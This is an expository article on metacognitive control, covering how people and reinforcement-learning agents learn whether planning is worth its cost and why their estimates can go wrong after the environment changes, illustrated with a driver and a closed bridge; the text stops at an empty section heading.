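# Learning when to plan, and what happens when the environment changes

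## What it means to learn when to plan

People, animals and some computer programs can choose an action in two ways. They can plan, by working out where each option would lead and taking the best one, or they can repeat what has worked before. Planning takes time and effort while repetition takes almost none, so they also need a way to tell when planning is worthwhile. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study how people and machines learn this from experience. What a person or machine has learned can become outdated if, for example, planning rarely helped in the past but the environment changes so that it now does.

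A driver who has used the same road home from work for years hears on the radio that the bridge on that road has closed. She could use what she knows of the local roads to compare the routes that avoid the bridge. This is planning, which means choosing an action by working out its consequences at the time of choice, using a model of the environment (here, her mental map of the town). Or she could turn left at the church toward the bridge, as she always has. She would then be relying on a cached value, a stored estimate of how good an action is, which she has learned from past rewards and uses without planning. Researchers call control by planning *model-based* and control by cached values *model-free*.

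Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described caching as inflexible, though it takes little computation, because a cached value is a single number with no record of the outcomes behind it. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, illustrate this inflexibility with a blocked road. The cached value of a turn combines everything the driver can expect after it, including the bridge, the quiet streets and arriving home. Because she has stored only the total, she can't subtract the bridge when she hears that it is blocked, and the value doesn't change. It falls only after she has made the turn, met the barrier and got home late, probably more than once.

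When a route is blocked, a driver who plans with an internal model, like a map, needs to change only one part of it. Every value the driver then computes from the model reflects the change, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) point out in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. But possible routes branch at every junction, so searching them takes time and memory, and according to Daw and colleagues, errors build up with each further step of the search.

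So besides a map and a set of habits, the driver needs a metacontrol policy, a rule for deciding whether and how much to plan before acting. After a few hundred uneventful drives, her rule will probably be not to plan on this road, which works well as long as the bridge stays open.

### The net value of planning

Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, observes that a computation has value only through the actions it alters. Whether planning pays therefore depends on how much better the chosen action gets, and on what the planning costs. The difference is the net value of planning. For a situation $s$,

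$$N(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_{\text{plan}})\big] - Q(s, a_{\text{cache}}) - C(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward that really follows, on average and in the long run, from taking action $a$. The action $a_{\text{plan}}$ is the one the agent would choose after planning, $a_{\text{cache}}$ is the one it would choose without, and $C(s)$ is the cost of planning in the same units. Suppose the driver counts in minutes and needs two of them to think about her route. On an ordinary evening she would think, conclude that the usual road is best, and be two minutes worse off: $N = 0 - 2 = -2$. With the bridge closed, the usual road costs her an extra 25 minutes, and $N = 25 - 2 = 23$.

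The first term is hard to estimate because the benefit of planning depends on which action it would select, and the obvious way to find that out is to plan.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) analyses how hard it is to decide when to plan while the world keeps changing, as when a Mars rover deliberates while a sandstorm closes in. Deciding optimally at every step whether to think or act is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the work the planner already does. Lin still calls this impractical. The decision takes appreciably more computation than the planning it was meant to reduce, and may require running the planner to the end, which leaves nothing to save. The agent must also decide how long to spend on the decision, which is another decision of the same sort, and so on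 without end. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) proves that dividing deliberation among several possible actions is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is extremely simple, so no known method solves every large instance in a practical amount of time. Sezener concludes that an agent with a good planner is likely to do worse with perfect decisions about when to plan than with no such decisions at all, though a rough method that takes little computation can beat both.

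One quick way to estimate the benefit of planning is to use the values stored by the habit system. In the model that Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) propose in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, this system stores a spread of possible values for each action. Where the spreads of two actions overlap, knowing the exact values might change the choice, and the model uses the expected gain from that knowledge as the benefit of planning. The agent plans if this gain exceeds what it could have earned in the time planning takes, calculated as that time multiplied by the average reward per unit of time. However, years of smooth driving leave very little spread, and a radio bulletin does not widen it. Keramati and colleagues concede that when a change reaches only the planning system, as a spoken instruction does, the signal that should trigger planning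 stays the same.

The more general proposal is metacognitive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of planning by trial and error. The agent plans on some occasions and acts straight away on others, and learns to associate features of the situation with how well each choice turned out. It thus learns a metacontrol policy from the rewards and penalties that follow its decisions about planning. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) suggest that people get round the intractable problem this way. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) showed that a machine can do it too. They tested their learned policy on deciding when to stop deliberating and answer, a small problem with a known best solution, and it earned at most 5.19 per cent less than the optimum. However, training and test came from the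 same problem, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform if the environment changed in between.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

So far planning has been a single act that one either performs or skips. In practice a planner can think a little, look at the result and think some more. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, set this out as a formal decision problem, and later work such as He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, uses it in much the same form. It is a meta-level decision process:

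$$M_{\text{meta}} = (\mathcal{B},\ \mathcal{C} \cup \{\bot\},\ T,\ r)$$

The states $\mathcal{B}$ are belief states, which describe what the agent currently believes about the world and hence about its options. The actions are single computations $\mathcal{C}$, for instance simulating one route, together with a special action $\bot$ that ends deliberation and starts acting. $T$ gives the probability that a computation turns one belief state into another. The reward, in the notation of Callaway and colleagues, has two parts:

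$$r(b,c) = -\text{cost}(c), \qquad r(b,\bot) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[U_\pi(\theta)\big]$$

The agent receives a penalty for each computation and no reward until it stops. It then receives the expected return of the best available course of action $\pi$, given its beliefs $b$ about the unknown features $\theta$ of the world. Callaway and colleagues use the example of an emergency manager who must choose which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She learns something about the danger to one city from each simulation, but she must eventually stop simulating and give the order.

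He and colleagues had people guide a spider through a maze in which each click revealed the points hidden at one location and deducted 1 or 5 points. The value of clicking is easy to calculate for a single fork with one hidden amount on each side, equally likely to be −6, −4, −2, 2, 4 or 6. Someone who chooses without clicking can expect 0 points. Someone who first clicks on the left, then goes left if the amount is positive and right if it is negative, can expect 2 points before the deduction. The click therefore has a net value of +1 if it deducts 1 point and −3 if it deducts 5. Clicking on the other side as well adds at most 1 point on average before the deduction, whatever the first click revealed, so it never produces a net gain. The best policy is to plan with one click when clicks deduct 1 point and to choose without planning when they deduct 5. The same experiment also used another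 set of amounts: −1000, −100, −50, 50 and 100. With these, the first click is worth 160 points before the deduction, mostly because it lets people avoid the −1000. An agent that had correctly learned from the smaller amounts not to click at 5 points would now miss out on an average of 155 points at each fork.

Some computations help only in combination with others. A single simulation may leave the emergency manager too unsure to decide against evacuating a city, when two or more would have settled the question. Callaway and colleagues therefore define the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it *and continuing optimally*, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. Hay and colleagues note that a rule that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one. An agent that follows such a rule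 can therefore plan too little even if its environment has never changed.

The reward for stopping planning is the return the agent expects under its own beliefs. Callaway and colleagues remark that this matches the true reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. After the world changes, the model may well be wrong. An agent could then solve its meta-level problem perfectly and still plan too little, because its map still shows a bridge that is gone. From the outside, this looks like a bad rule about when to plan, but the fault is in the agent's model.

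### Three kinds of shift

A shift is a change in goals, rewards or the workings of the environment that comes after the agent has learned its metacontrol policy.

A goal can lose its value, as a driver's old street does when she moves house. Drummond and Niv describe people who can plan the route to their new home but turn off towards the old address when they are talking to a friend or listening to the radio. In the laboratory version, called outcome devaluation, experimenters make a food or other reward unattractive after training.

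The structure of the environment can also change while the goal stays the same, as when the bridge closes. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, distinguish the two cases: a loss of value alters the reward function $R(s,a)$, and a closed bridge alters the transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of reaching each place after each action. In both cases, a purely model-free agent must generally travel from the starting point to the altered place before its choice at the start can improve, whereas a planner that has learned of the change can choose correctly on the first attempt. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test of both cases in people. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later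 part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, before choosing between the two starting stimuli. Because they have not revisited the starting stimuli since the swap, their old cached values would lead them to choose the wrong one.

Finally, the mix of easy and hard situations can change. The driver becomes a courier and now spends most of her day on streets she has never seen. No road has closed, but she is far more often in situations where planning helps. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, study an agent that has a reactive policy, which is a trained mapping from situation to action without planning, and a slower planner, which helps most in situations that the reactive policy did not meet in training. A metacontrol policy that can recognize those situations should still choose well after this shift, but one that has learned only that planning seldom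 helps enough on average will not. Labiosa and Hanna point out that if the metacontrol policy takes the raw situation as input, situations unfamiliar to the reactive policy will be unfamiliar to the metacontrol policy too. They therefore give it a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty instead.

### The claim, and what would test it

Write $\hat{N}(s)$ for the net value of planning as the learned metacontrol policy estimates it. The claim under examination is that after a shift this estimate lies below the true value, and that the agent, though able to plan, does not. For behaviour to suffer, the error has to be large enough to change the sign:

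$$\hat{N}(s) \le 0 < N(s)$$

If the driver thinks planning would save her 20 minutes when it would save her 23, she plans anyway. If she still uses her estimate for an ordinary evening, −2 minutes, she doesn't plan and drives to the closed bridge. This error is under-planning, a case of misgeneralization, which means applying a learned rule where it no longer fits. The opposite error is over-planning, where $\hat{N}(s) > 0 \ge N(s)$, as when a driver who got used to closures over the winter keeps studying the map every evening long after the bridge has reopened. Over-planning deserves as much attention, because if learners err about equally in both directions, the more likely explanation is that they adjust slowly to any change, and we need not assume a specific bias towards cached values.

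A driver who arrives at a road barrier may never have heard about the closure, or she may be too busy to think, so her choice of route is weak evidence of how she values planning. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to hold numbers in memory during a decision task. On those trials, planning had almost no influence on their choices. The memory task limited their capacity to plan, so the result doesn't show how they valued planning. A clean test therefore has to establish that the agent can still plan in the new conditions, with a model that includes the change.

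The test also needs a known true value of planning, and the best-known laboratory task for people, the two-step task of Daw and colleagues, doesn't supply a useful one. A participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and the chances of finding treasure there drift slowly. The task distinguishes people who plan from people who act from habit quite well. But when Kool and colleagues simulated agents ranging from purely model-free to purely model-based, they found no systematic difference in earnings. Planning and earnings were also uncorrelated in the people they tested, so someone who plans less in this task is not making a mistake.

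We should consider the effort planning takes as carefully as its benefits. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) found that people rely less on planning when they must search deeper for the same rewards. If a change in the environment makes planning harder, planning less may be the right response.

In small artificial problems, researchers can calculate the best amount of planning. In the task that He and Lieder analyse, the best strategy uses 1.67 planning operations on average. Participants whose behaviour best fitted a model that, after every operation, estimates the return from stopping averaged only 0.43, even though the best strategy stayed the same throughout. A shortfall after a shift is therefore weak evidence that the shift caused it, unless the experimenter also knows how much the same people planned before the shift, or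 how much people plan when they have learned in the new conditions from the start.

That comparison requires a measure of planning separate from the action, since a driver who turns left at the church may have thought hard and misjudged the detour. Clicks in a maze provide one, because participants can learn the hidden amounts in advance only by paying to see them. But a count of zero clicks is hard to interpret. He and colleagues excluded 15 of their 208 participants because they never clicked. If some of those 15 were facing the −1000, they may have been the clearest under-planners in the study, or they may just not have been trying.

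## How the value of planning is learned, and why the estimate can be wrong after a change

People who never click in the spider maze may have learned, there or long before, that looking ahead doesn't pay. How they could arrive at that estimate, and how quickly they would drop it once it became false, depends on how they learn. The simplest learning rule moves an old estimate part of the way towards each new observation:

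$$\hat{N} \leftarrow \hat{N} + \alpha\,(x - \hat{N})$$

Here $x$ is the net gain from planning that the agent has just observed, and the learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward $x$. Suppose a driver with a learning rate of 0.1 expects planning to lose her 2 minutes and finds that it saves 23. Her new estimate is $-2 + 0.1 \times 25 = 0.5$ minutes, so she will plan on the next such evening. Researchers have proposed more elaborate rules for people, mainly because people hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice and must apply what they learn in one situation to others.

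### Predicting the value of each computation

Two models in this literature share the abbreviation LVOC: the Learned Value of Computation and the Learned Value of Control. The Learned Value of Computation, which He and colleagues tested on the clicks in their maze, estimates what a single planning operation $c$ is worth in a belief state $b$. It uses a weighted sum:

$$Q_{\text{meta}}(b,c) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{52} w_j\, f_j(b,c)$$

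The features $f_j$ describe the operation and what the agent already knows, such as how uncertain the amount at a location is, or whether the path already looks too bad to be worth more thought. The agent learns the weights $w_j$.

To adjust the weights, the agent needs a target, some figure for what the operation turned out to be worth. A single planning step seldom pays off at once, so the model adds the step's immediate reward (usually a cost) to its own prediction for the next step:

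$$\hat{Q}(b,c) = r_{\text{meta}}(b,c) + \sum_j \mu_j\, f_j(b',c')$$

Here $b'$ is the belief state after the operation, $c'$ is the operation that the current policy picks next, and $\mu_j$ is the agent's average estimate of each weight. If a click subtracts 1 point and the agent values the next step at 3, the target is 2. The model fits its weights to such targets by Bayesian linear regression, which keeps a probability distribution over the weights and narrows it as evidence accumulates. To choose an operation, the model draws several sets of weights from this distribution, averages them and performs the operation with the highest predicted value. When the agent has little experience, the draws vary widely, so it tries many operations. The model also occasionally chooses at random.

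The target includes the agent's own prediction for later steps, so outdated predictions are corrected more slowly. The emergency manager's first simulation may be worthwhile only if she runs a second. As long as she undervalues the second, the target for the first stays low too, so her estimate for the first can't rise until she relearns the value of the second. The driver's cached value for the turn towards the bridge is slow to correct for the same reason.

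*How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) also considers a coarser kind of learning. Its strategy-selection model learns the average return of each of 38 complete planning strategies, such as acting without planning or inspecting only the final outcomes. The model has no weights to tune, but it can only choose among strategies it already has.

### Adjusting the policy directly

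An agent can also learn when to plan without estimating what planning is worth. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from machine learning, adjusts the probabilities with which the agent performs each operation. He and colleagues write its update after each trial as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{O} \gamma^{t-1}\, r_{\text{meta}}(b_t,c_t)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(c_t \mid b_t)$$

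where $\pi_\theta(c\mid b)$ is the probability of operation $c$ under the weights $\theta$, $O$ is the number of operations in the trial, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later steps less influence. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make the chosen operation more probable. A large reward moves them far in that direction, and a penalty moves them the other way.

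In the simplest case the agent has one weight and either plans, with probability $p$, or acts at once. The average change in the weight per trial then works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\, N$$

with $N$ the true net value of planning. At $p = 0.5$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, but at $p = 0.02$ it is 0.0196, about 13 times smaller. An agent that has almost settled on never planning is therefore very slow to respond when planning starts to pay. On each trial without planning, any reward above zero, however disappointing, makes it slightly more likely to skip planning again, because this version of the rule does not compare the reward with what the agent used to earn.

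He and Lieder (2023), in *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, add a rule that ignores reward. In their model of mental habits, the more often a person has performed a planning operation, the more likely she is to perform it again. She would therefore keep planning as much as usual after any change in the environment, even if more or less planning would now be better.

External rewards come too rarely to teach a learner much about single thoughts. Both teams therefore test versions of their models in which the agent rewards itself for useful information. The internal reward for moving from belief state $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$ is

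$$PR = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\pi_{b_{t+1}}} \mid b_{t+1}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\pi_{b_t}} \mid b_{t+1}\big]$$

Both terms use the new beliefs. The first is the expected return of the path that now looks best, and the second is the expected return of the path the agent would have taken before. Suppose the agent was about to go left at the fork with hidden amounts from −6 to 6. If it clicks on the left and finds −6, going right is better by 6 points, so the internal reward is 6. If it finds +6, it still goes left and the reward is zero. The reward averages 2 points over the six possible amounts, which is what the click is worth before the deduction.

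### Learned Value of Control

*Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) extends value-based learning to mental effort of every kind. It focuses on cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response. In the Stroop task, for example, people must suppress the urge to read a printed colour word and name its ink colour instead. The theory also covers planning, because one control signal can start an entire planning strategy.

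Working out whether an effort is worthwhile takes time, and by then the automatic response may already be under way. Lieder and colleagues therefore propose that people learn to predict the value of control from features of the situation. In the Learned Value of Control model, the predicted value of applying control signals $c$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat{V}(s,c) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k^{(f)} f_k(s) + \sum_l w_l^{(c)} c_l + \sum_{k,l} w_{k,l}^{(f\times c)} f_k(s)\,c_l - \text{cost}(c) - w^{(T)}T$$

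The first sum covers the situation, and the second covers the intensity of each control signal. The double sum represents how much more or less an effort is worth when a given feature is present. The last two terms subtract the effort and the response time $T$.

If control is simply a matter of planning ($c=1$) or not ($c=0$), we can get the estimated net value of planning by subtracting one prediction from the other. Everything that doesn't involve $c$ cancels, except for the extra time $\Delta T$ that planning takes:

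$$\hat{N}(s) = w^{(c)} + \sum_k w_k^{(f\times c)} f_k(s) - \Delta\text{cost} - w^{(T)}\Delta T$$

So the estimate starts from a fixed amount, and each feature of the situation raises or lowers it independently of the others.

The model learns its weights by Bayesian updating and, like the Learned Value of Computation, chooses by drawing from the distribution. When control can vary in strength, the model starts from the level it used on the previous trial and adjusts gradually. Lieder and colleagues point out that time pressure could cut this adjustment short. A hurried person might then carry over her earlier level of effort even though she had learned that a different level would be better, and an observer could easily mistake this for a wrong estimate.

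Lieder and colleagues found that the model reproduced the main results of five earlier experiments on attention and control better than two simpler learning models. In one experiment, people searched for a letter that always appeared inside a green circle. When the letter began to appear equally often in circles of other colours, people kept looking at green first and took longer to find it, as the model predicts. But people had learned the regularity slowly and unlearned it quickly, and the model has trouble matching both speeds. Its updating rule is optimal only in an environment that doesn't change. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism that detects changes and then discounts old experience or learns faster.

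### Shifts that the features do not register

In these models the agent's estimate depends on the situation only through the features, so a shift that doesn't change the features doesn't change the estimate until new outcomes alter the weights. Say the driver's features are the road, the time of day and the weather. On the evening the bridge closes, all three have their usual values, so she still estimates the value of planning at −2 minutes.

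She could also have a feature for whether the radio has reported a closure. But if she has never heard such a report, she has learned nothing about that feature's weight, because each update changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, and this feature's value has always been zero. If she starts with a neutral expectation, hearing the report leaves her average estimate at −2.

An agent that draws its weights at random has some protection here, because it is still very uncertain about a weight it has never had reason to adjust. Suppose the standard deviation of this uncertainty is 10 minutes. An agent that averages two draws, as Lieder and colleagues' model did in their simulations, would plan on about 39 per cent of the evenings when it hears such a report. An agent that used only its average estimate would never plan. The protection disappears if the driver has heard hundreds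 of reports about roads she doesn't use, because she has learned with some confidence that they don't matter.

### New combinations of familiar features

Suppose that the driver has two ways home, over the bridge and through a tunnel. When a sign says that the bridge is closed, she takes the tunnel out of habit. When a sign says that the tunnel is closed, she takes the bridge. She has no need to plan in either case, so she learns that planning is worth −2 minutes on ordinary evenings and that neither sign makes any difference. One evening both signs are lit. An additive rule gives

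$$\hat{N} = -2 + 0 + 0 = -2$$

although both of her habits now fail and planning might save her 23 minutes. She has noticed the shift, her features describe it fully, and her estimates for all the earlier evenings were right. The error comes from adding up the effects of two signs that matter only in combination.

The Learned Value of Control formula multiplies features by control signals but doesn't multiply features by each other, so it can't represent this case. Adding a term for both signs together would solve the problem, but the driver could learn its weight only on evenings when both roads were closed. With 52 features there are 1,326 such pairs, and she will never encounter most of them. Lieder and colleagues predict that learning can do harm when the value of control isn't additive, and they cite a Stroop experiment in which people applied control to a new combination of cues where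 it was no longer worthwhile.

### Agents that stop planning and stop learning about it

Someone who has burnt herself on a hot stove may avoid cold ones too, and so never find out that they are harmless. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses this "hot stove effect". Learners who underrate an option seldom try it, so their mistake persists, while those who overrate it keep trying it and correct their mistake. Denrell shows that this bias arises even if people only sample a disappointing option less, rather than avoiding it completely as earlier theory had assumed.

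He illustrates this with an option whose payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average +1, the ten later ones bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the single later sample brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but later samples dilute the bad ones less, so the expected final average is −0.141. About 59 per cent of learners end up below zero, although each has correctly averaged what she saw. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705.

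Denrell proves that this holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as the later sample gets larger as the first average rises. A Bayesian learner who correctly accounts for sample size has no bias on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most such learners still end up with an estimate that is too low. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so it fades slowly for someone who has nearly stopped sampling.

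Denrell does not discuss planning, but his argument applies to it if an agent can learn the value of planning only by planning. Suppose the driver has just moved to town. She doesn't know the streets well and her first few planned routes end in dead ends, so she gives up planning and follows the main road. Two years later she knows the streets and could plan good routes, but her estimate of the value of planning is still based on those early failures. The estimate is out of date because her ability to plan has improved, even though the environment has stayed the same.

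Such a belief is what *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) calls a learning trap, a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. One such trap comes from selective attention. People in the paper's experiments fell into it reliably, even when the experimenters took steps they had predicted would help. A driver who decided early on that only the weather matters for planning might learn to ignore road signs, and her features would then miss later shifts.

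*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* discusses the same problem in animals whose environment people have rapidly changed. It explains why these animals may keep avoiding things that would benefit them, even though they can learn. One mechanism it considers is how they adapt their sampling.

One way to correct a wrong estimate is to keep trying the option that looks worse. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes a task in which learners who pursue immediate reward can draw the wrong conclusions. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better. But exploring can mean giving up reward, and an agent that draws its weights from a narrowing distribution explores less as it grows more certain.

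### Decisions that come before feedback

If the bridge closes on the evening when the driver is rushing to hospital, a rule that is corrected after even one bad journey is corrected too late. She may also learn little about planning from the feedback she gets. For example, if she gets home 25 minutes late, she may blame the traffic rather than her failure to plan.

The internal rewards for useful information can partly fill this gap, because an agent receives them while it is still thinking. The driver who compares routes and finds a better one learns that planning helps even before she starts the car. But an agent that never plans receives no internal rewards either. These rewards also depend on the agent's beliefs. If the driver's map still shows the bridge, she finds no better route and again learns that planning was a waste of time.

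### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the source of evidence matters. On each trial, a correct choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Planning always finds the correct choice but deducts 1 point, so it earns 9. The cached values give the correct choice on 95 per cent of trials, so acting without planning earns 9.5 on average and planning has a net value of −0.5. After a shift, the cached values are right on only 20 per cent of trials, so acting without planning earns 2 on average and planning has a net value of +7. The learning rate is 0.01, and the results below are averages that ignore chance variation.

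Consider first an agent that tracks the rewards of both ways of choosing, starting from 9.5 for acting without planning and 9 for planning. After $n$ unplanned trials under the new conditions, its estimate for acting without planning is

$$2 + 7.5 \times 0.99^n$$

This falls below 9 after 7 trials. The agent then starts to plan, having lost 7 points on each of those trials, or 49 in all. It learned that it should plan without having to plan first, because the results of not planning were worse than it expected.

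It also recovered fast because planning had been only slightly unprofitable. If $m$ is the old margin against planning and $g$ the new margin in its favour, the number of updates needed is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 + m/g)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

rounded up. Suppose instead that planning costs 5 points and the cached values drop from 95 to 40 per cent accuracy. The old margin is then 4.5 and the new one is 1, and the same agent needs 170 trials.

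Another agent stores only the net value of planning and updates it only when it plans. Planning shows it the correct choice, so it can check whether its cached values would have led to the same one. Its estimate starts at −0.5 and also needs 7 updates to rise above zero. But if the agent plans on only 2 per cent of trials, those updates take about 350 trials. On 343 of them it acts without planning and loses 7 points each time, about 2,400 in total.

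Whether this agent explores too little depends on how often such shifts occur. Before the shift, the agent loses half a point each time it plans, which averages 0.01 points per trial at an exploration rate of 2 per cent. Doubling the rate would double this loss but save about 1,200 points after the shift. The higher rate would therefore produce a net gain if shifts like this one came more than once every 120,000 trials or so. An agent that has known only stable conditions cannot estimate that frequency from experience.

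Without feedback, neither agent corrects itself, so both keep losing 7 points per trial. If feedback arrives 100 trials late, the agent that tracks both rewards loses 749 points instead of 49.

Assuming a constant learning rate is favourable because it lets the agent keep adapting at the same rate. An agent that takes its environment to be stationary instead gives old and new observations equal weight, so the more experience it has, the more slowly its estimate changes. After $k$ observations that put the net value of planning at −0.5, its average becomes positive only after about $k/14$ observations of +7. With 1,400 old observations, it needs about 100 new ones. If it plans on 2 per cent of trials, collecting them takes about 5,000 trials.

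### Calculating the value of planning from uncertainty

The rule of Keramati and colleagues needs no past experience of planning, because the agent calculates the benefit afresh at each choice from the habit system's stored spreads of value. Write $\bar{Q}_1$ and $\bar{Q}_2$ for the averages of the best and second-best actions. If the agent were to learn that action $a$ is really worth $q$, it would gain

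$$G_a(q) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_2 - q & \text{if } a \text{ is the best action and } q < \bar{Q}_2 \\ q - \bar{Q}_1 & \text{if } a \text{ is another action and } q > \bar{Q}_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The top line covers a favourite that turns out worse than the runner-up, and the middle line covers an outsider that turns out better than the favourite. In all other cases the agent would choose as before and gain nothing. The agent doesn't know $q$, so it averages over the values that the habit system considers possible, and plans if the result exceeds the price of the time:

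$$\int G_a(q)\,P_a(q)\,dq \;>\; \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here $P_a(q)$ is the stored spread for action $a$, $\tau$ is the time planning takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per unit of time. Keramati and colleagues took the measure of benefit from *Bayesian Q-learning*, in which Dearden, Friedman and Russell developed it to decide when a learner should try an untested action.

Suppose the driver's usual road has been 10 minutes faster than the detour on average, and planning takes her 2 minutes. If her uncertainty about the usual road is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, exact knowledge would save her about 4 minutes on average, so she plans. If years of smooth driving have reduced the standard deviation to 2 minutes, exact knowledge would save her less than a millionth of a minute on average, so she drives off without planning. But if the bridge has closed that afternoon,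 planning would have saved her 25 minutes.

Once bad outcomes occur, an agent using this rule has an advantage over one that learns only by planning. The cached value of its usual action falls towards the values of the other actions, the spreads overlap again, and planning looks worthwhile even if the agent hasn't planned for years. Keramati and colleagues' simulated animals do return to planning after a food loses its value, but with a delay.

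Early success may make this delay longer in people. *Confidence Freeze* (2026) measured how often participants switched strategy after a run of losses. Across all participants, people switched on 32 per cent of trials after no losses, 35 per cent after one loss and 51 per cent after two. In the group with high early success, the rate rose noticeably less with each further loss. This is only indirect evidence about confident cached values, because switching strategy is not the same as starting to plan. But it suggests that people with a good record need more losses before they change strategy.

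The agent's estimate of the value of its time can also be outdated. Keramati and colleagues' agent bases this estimate on its average reward, which it updates gradually, at a rate of 0.02 in their simulations. After rewards fall, about half the difference between the old average and the new one remains after 34 updates. Until the estimate catches up, the agent overvalues its time and may skip planning that would now be worthwhile. A change in the agent's needs doesn't immediately affect the estimate either. Keramati and colleagues consider this a weakness of the model, because time should be worth more to a hungry animal than to a sated one.

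Other theories give control to whichever system has predicted better recently. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an arbitration module that monitors two kinds of error. Reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and received rewards, show how reliable the habit system is. State prediction errors, the differences between the expected and actual next situation, show how reliable the planner's model is. This rule also needs feedback, and the first feedback can be ambiguous. When the driver reaches the barrier, both her habit and her map have failed, since the map showed a road across the river. If her trust in the map falls as far as her trust in the habit, she has no more reason to plan than before.

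Habits may also influence an agent that has already decided to plan. *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* proposes that habit learning determines which futures people explore and how far, and reports that people planning routes through a maze used habitual information much as a Bayesian model predicts. Relying on habits saves effort while they are a good guide, but after the environment changes, an agent might plan at length and still mainly consider the routes that used to be best.

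### Too much planning from the same rules

None of these rules has a built-in preference for cached values, and with a different history they lead to over-planning. In a reversed version of the worked example, the agents first learn while the cached values are right on 20 per cent of trials, and both come to plan all the time. When their accuracy then rises to 95 per cent, the agents lose half a point on every trial in which they plan.

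The agent that stores only the net value now gets evidence on every trial, because it always plans. It needs 270 updates to bring its estimate down from +7 to below zero, and loses 135 points in the process. The agent that tracks both rewards still estimates that acting without planning earns 2 points, and it cannot correct this estimate as long as it always plans. If it skips planning on 2 per cent of trials, it needs 13,500 trials to correct the error.

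| What the agent learns | Planning starts to pay | Planning stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards for planning and for acting without it | About 7 trials, 49 points lost | About 13,500 trials, 6,600 points lost |
| Net value only, updated when it plans | About 350 trials, 2,400 points lost | About 270 trials, 135 points lost |

Whether learning by trial and error produces a bias towards under-planning therefore depends on which quantity has changed and whether the agent's current behaviour gives it any evidence about that quantity. Denrell's theorem also has a reverse case, in which learners who take more samples after a bad start end up with estimates that are too high on average. Someone who plans more after a plan fails could come to overrate planning in this way.

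Keramati and colleagues' rule can lead to over-planning in stable conditions. When two actions are worth the same, their stored spreads keep overlapping however long the agent trains, so it keeps deliberating over a choice that makes no difference. This deliberation is useful only once one of the two rewards loses its value, when it lets the agent respond at once. The rule also assumes that planning delivers perfect information. In a completely new task, the habit system's estimates are very uncertain, which makes planning look valuable, but the planner has no information yet either. Keramati and colleagues concede that the agent then wastes time it could have used to explore.

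Features can mislead people into too much effort as well as too little. Lieder and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned to choose her words carefully on a certain topic. An email on that topic arrives five minutes before she has to give a talk, and she starts composing the perfect reply when she should be thinking about the opening sentence of her talk.

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop planning. The basic Learned Value of Computation model kept planning long after people would have stopped, so Jain and colleagues added a separate stopping rule. In one version that He and Lieder tested, the person becomes likely to stop when the expected score of the best path found so far exceeds her average past score. Her memory of that average becomes less noisy with every trial, so she applies the rule more consistently as she gains experience.

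This kind of threshold fails whether the stakes rise or fall. Suppose someone whose scores have averaged 2 points comes to a fork where each side hides −1000, −100, −50, 50 or 100. She clicks on the left, finds 50 and almost certainly stops. A second click would have gained her another 10 points on average, with only 5 deducted for the click. Someone used to scores of 50 who comes to a fork with amounts between −6 and 6 finds nothing that satisfies her, so she clicks on both sides and has 5 points deducted each time. On average, she ends up about 7.6 points worse off than if she had not planned.

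## Experiments in which people learn how much to plan

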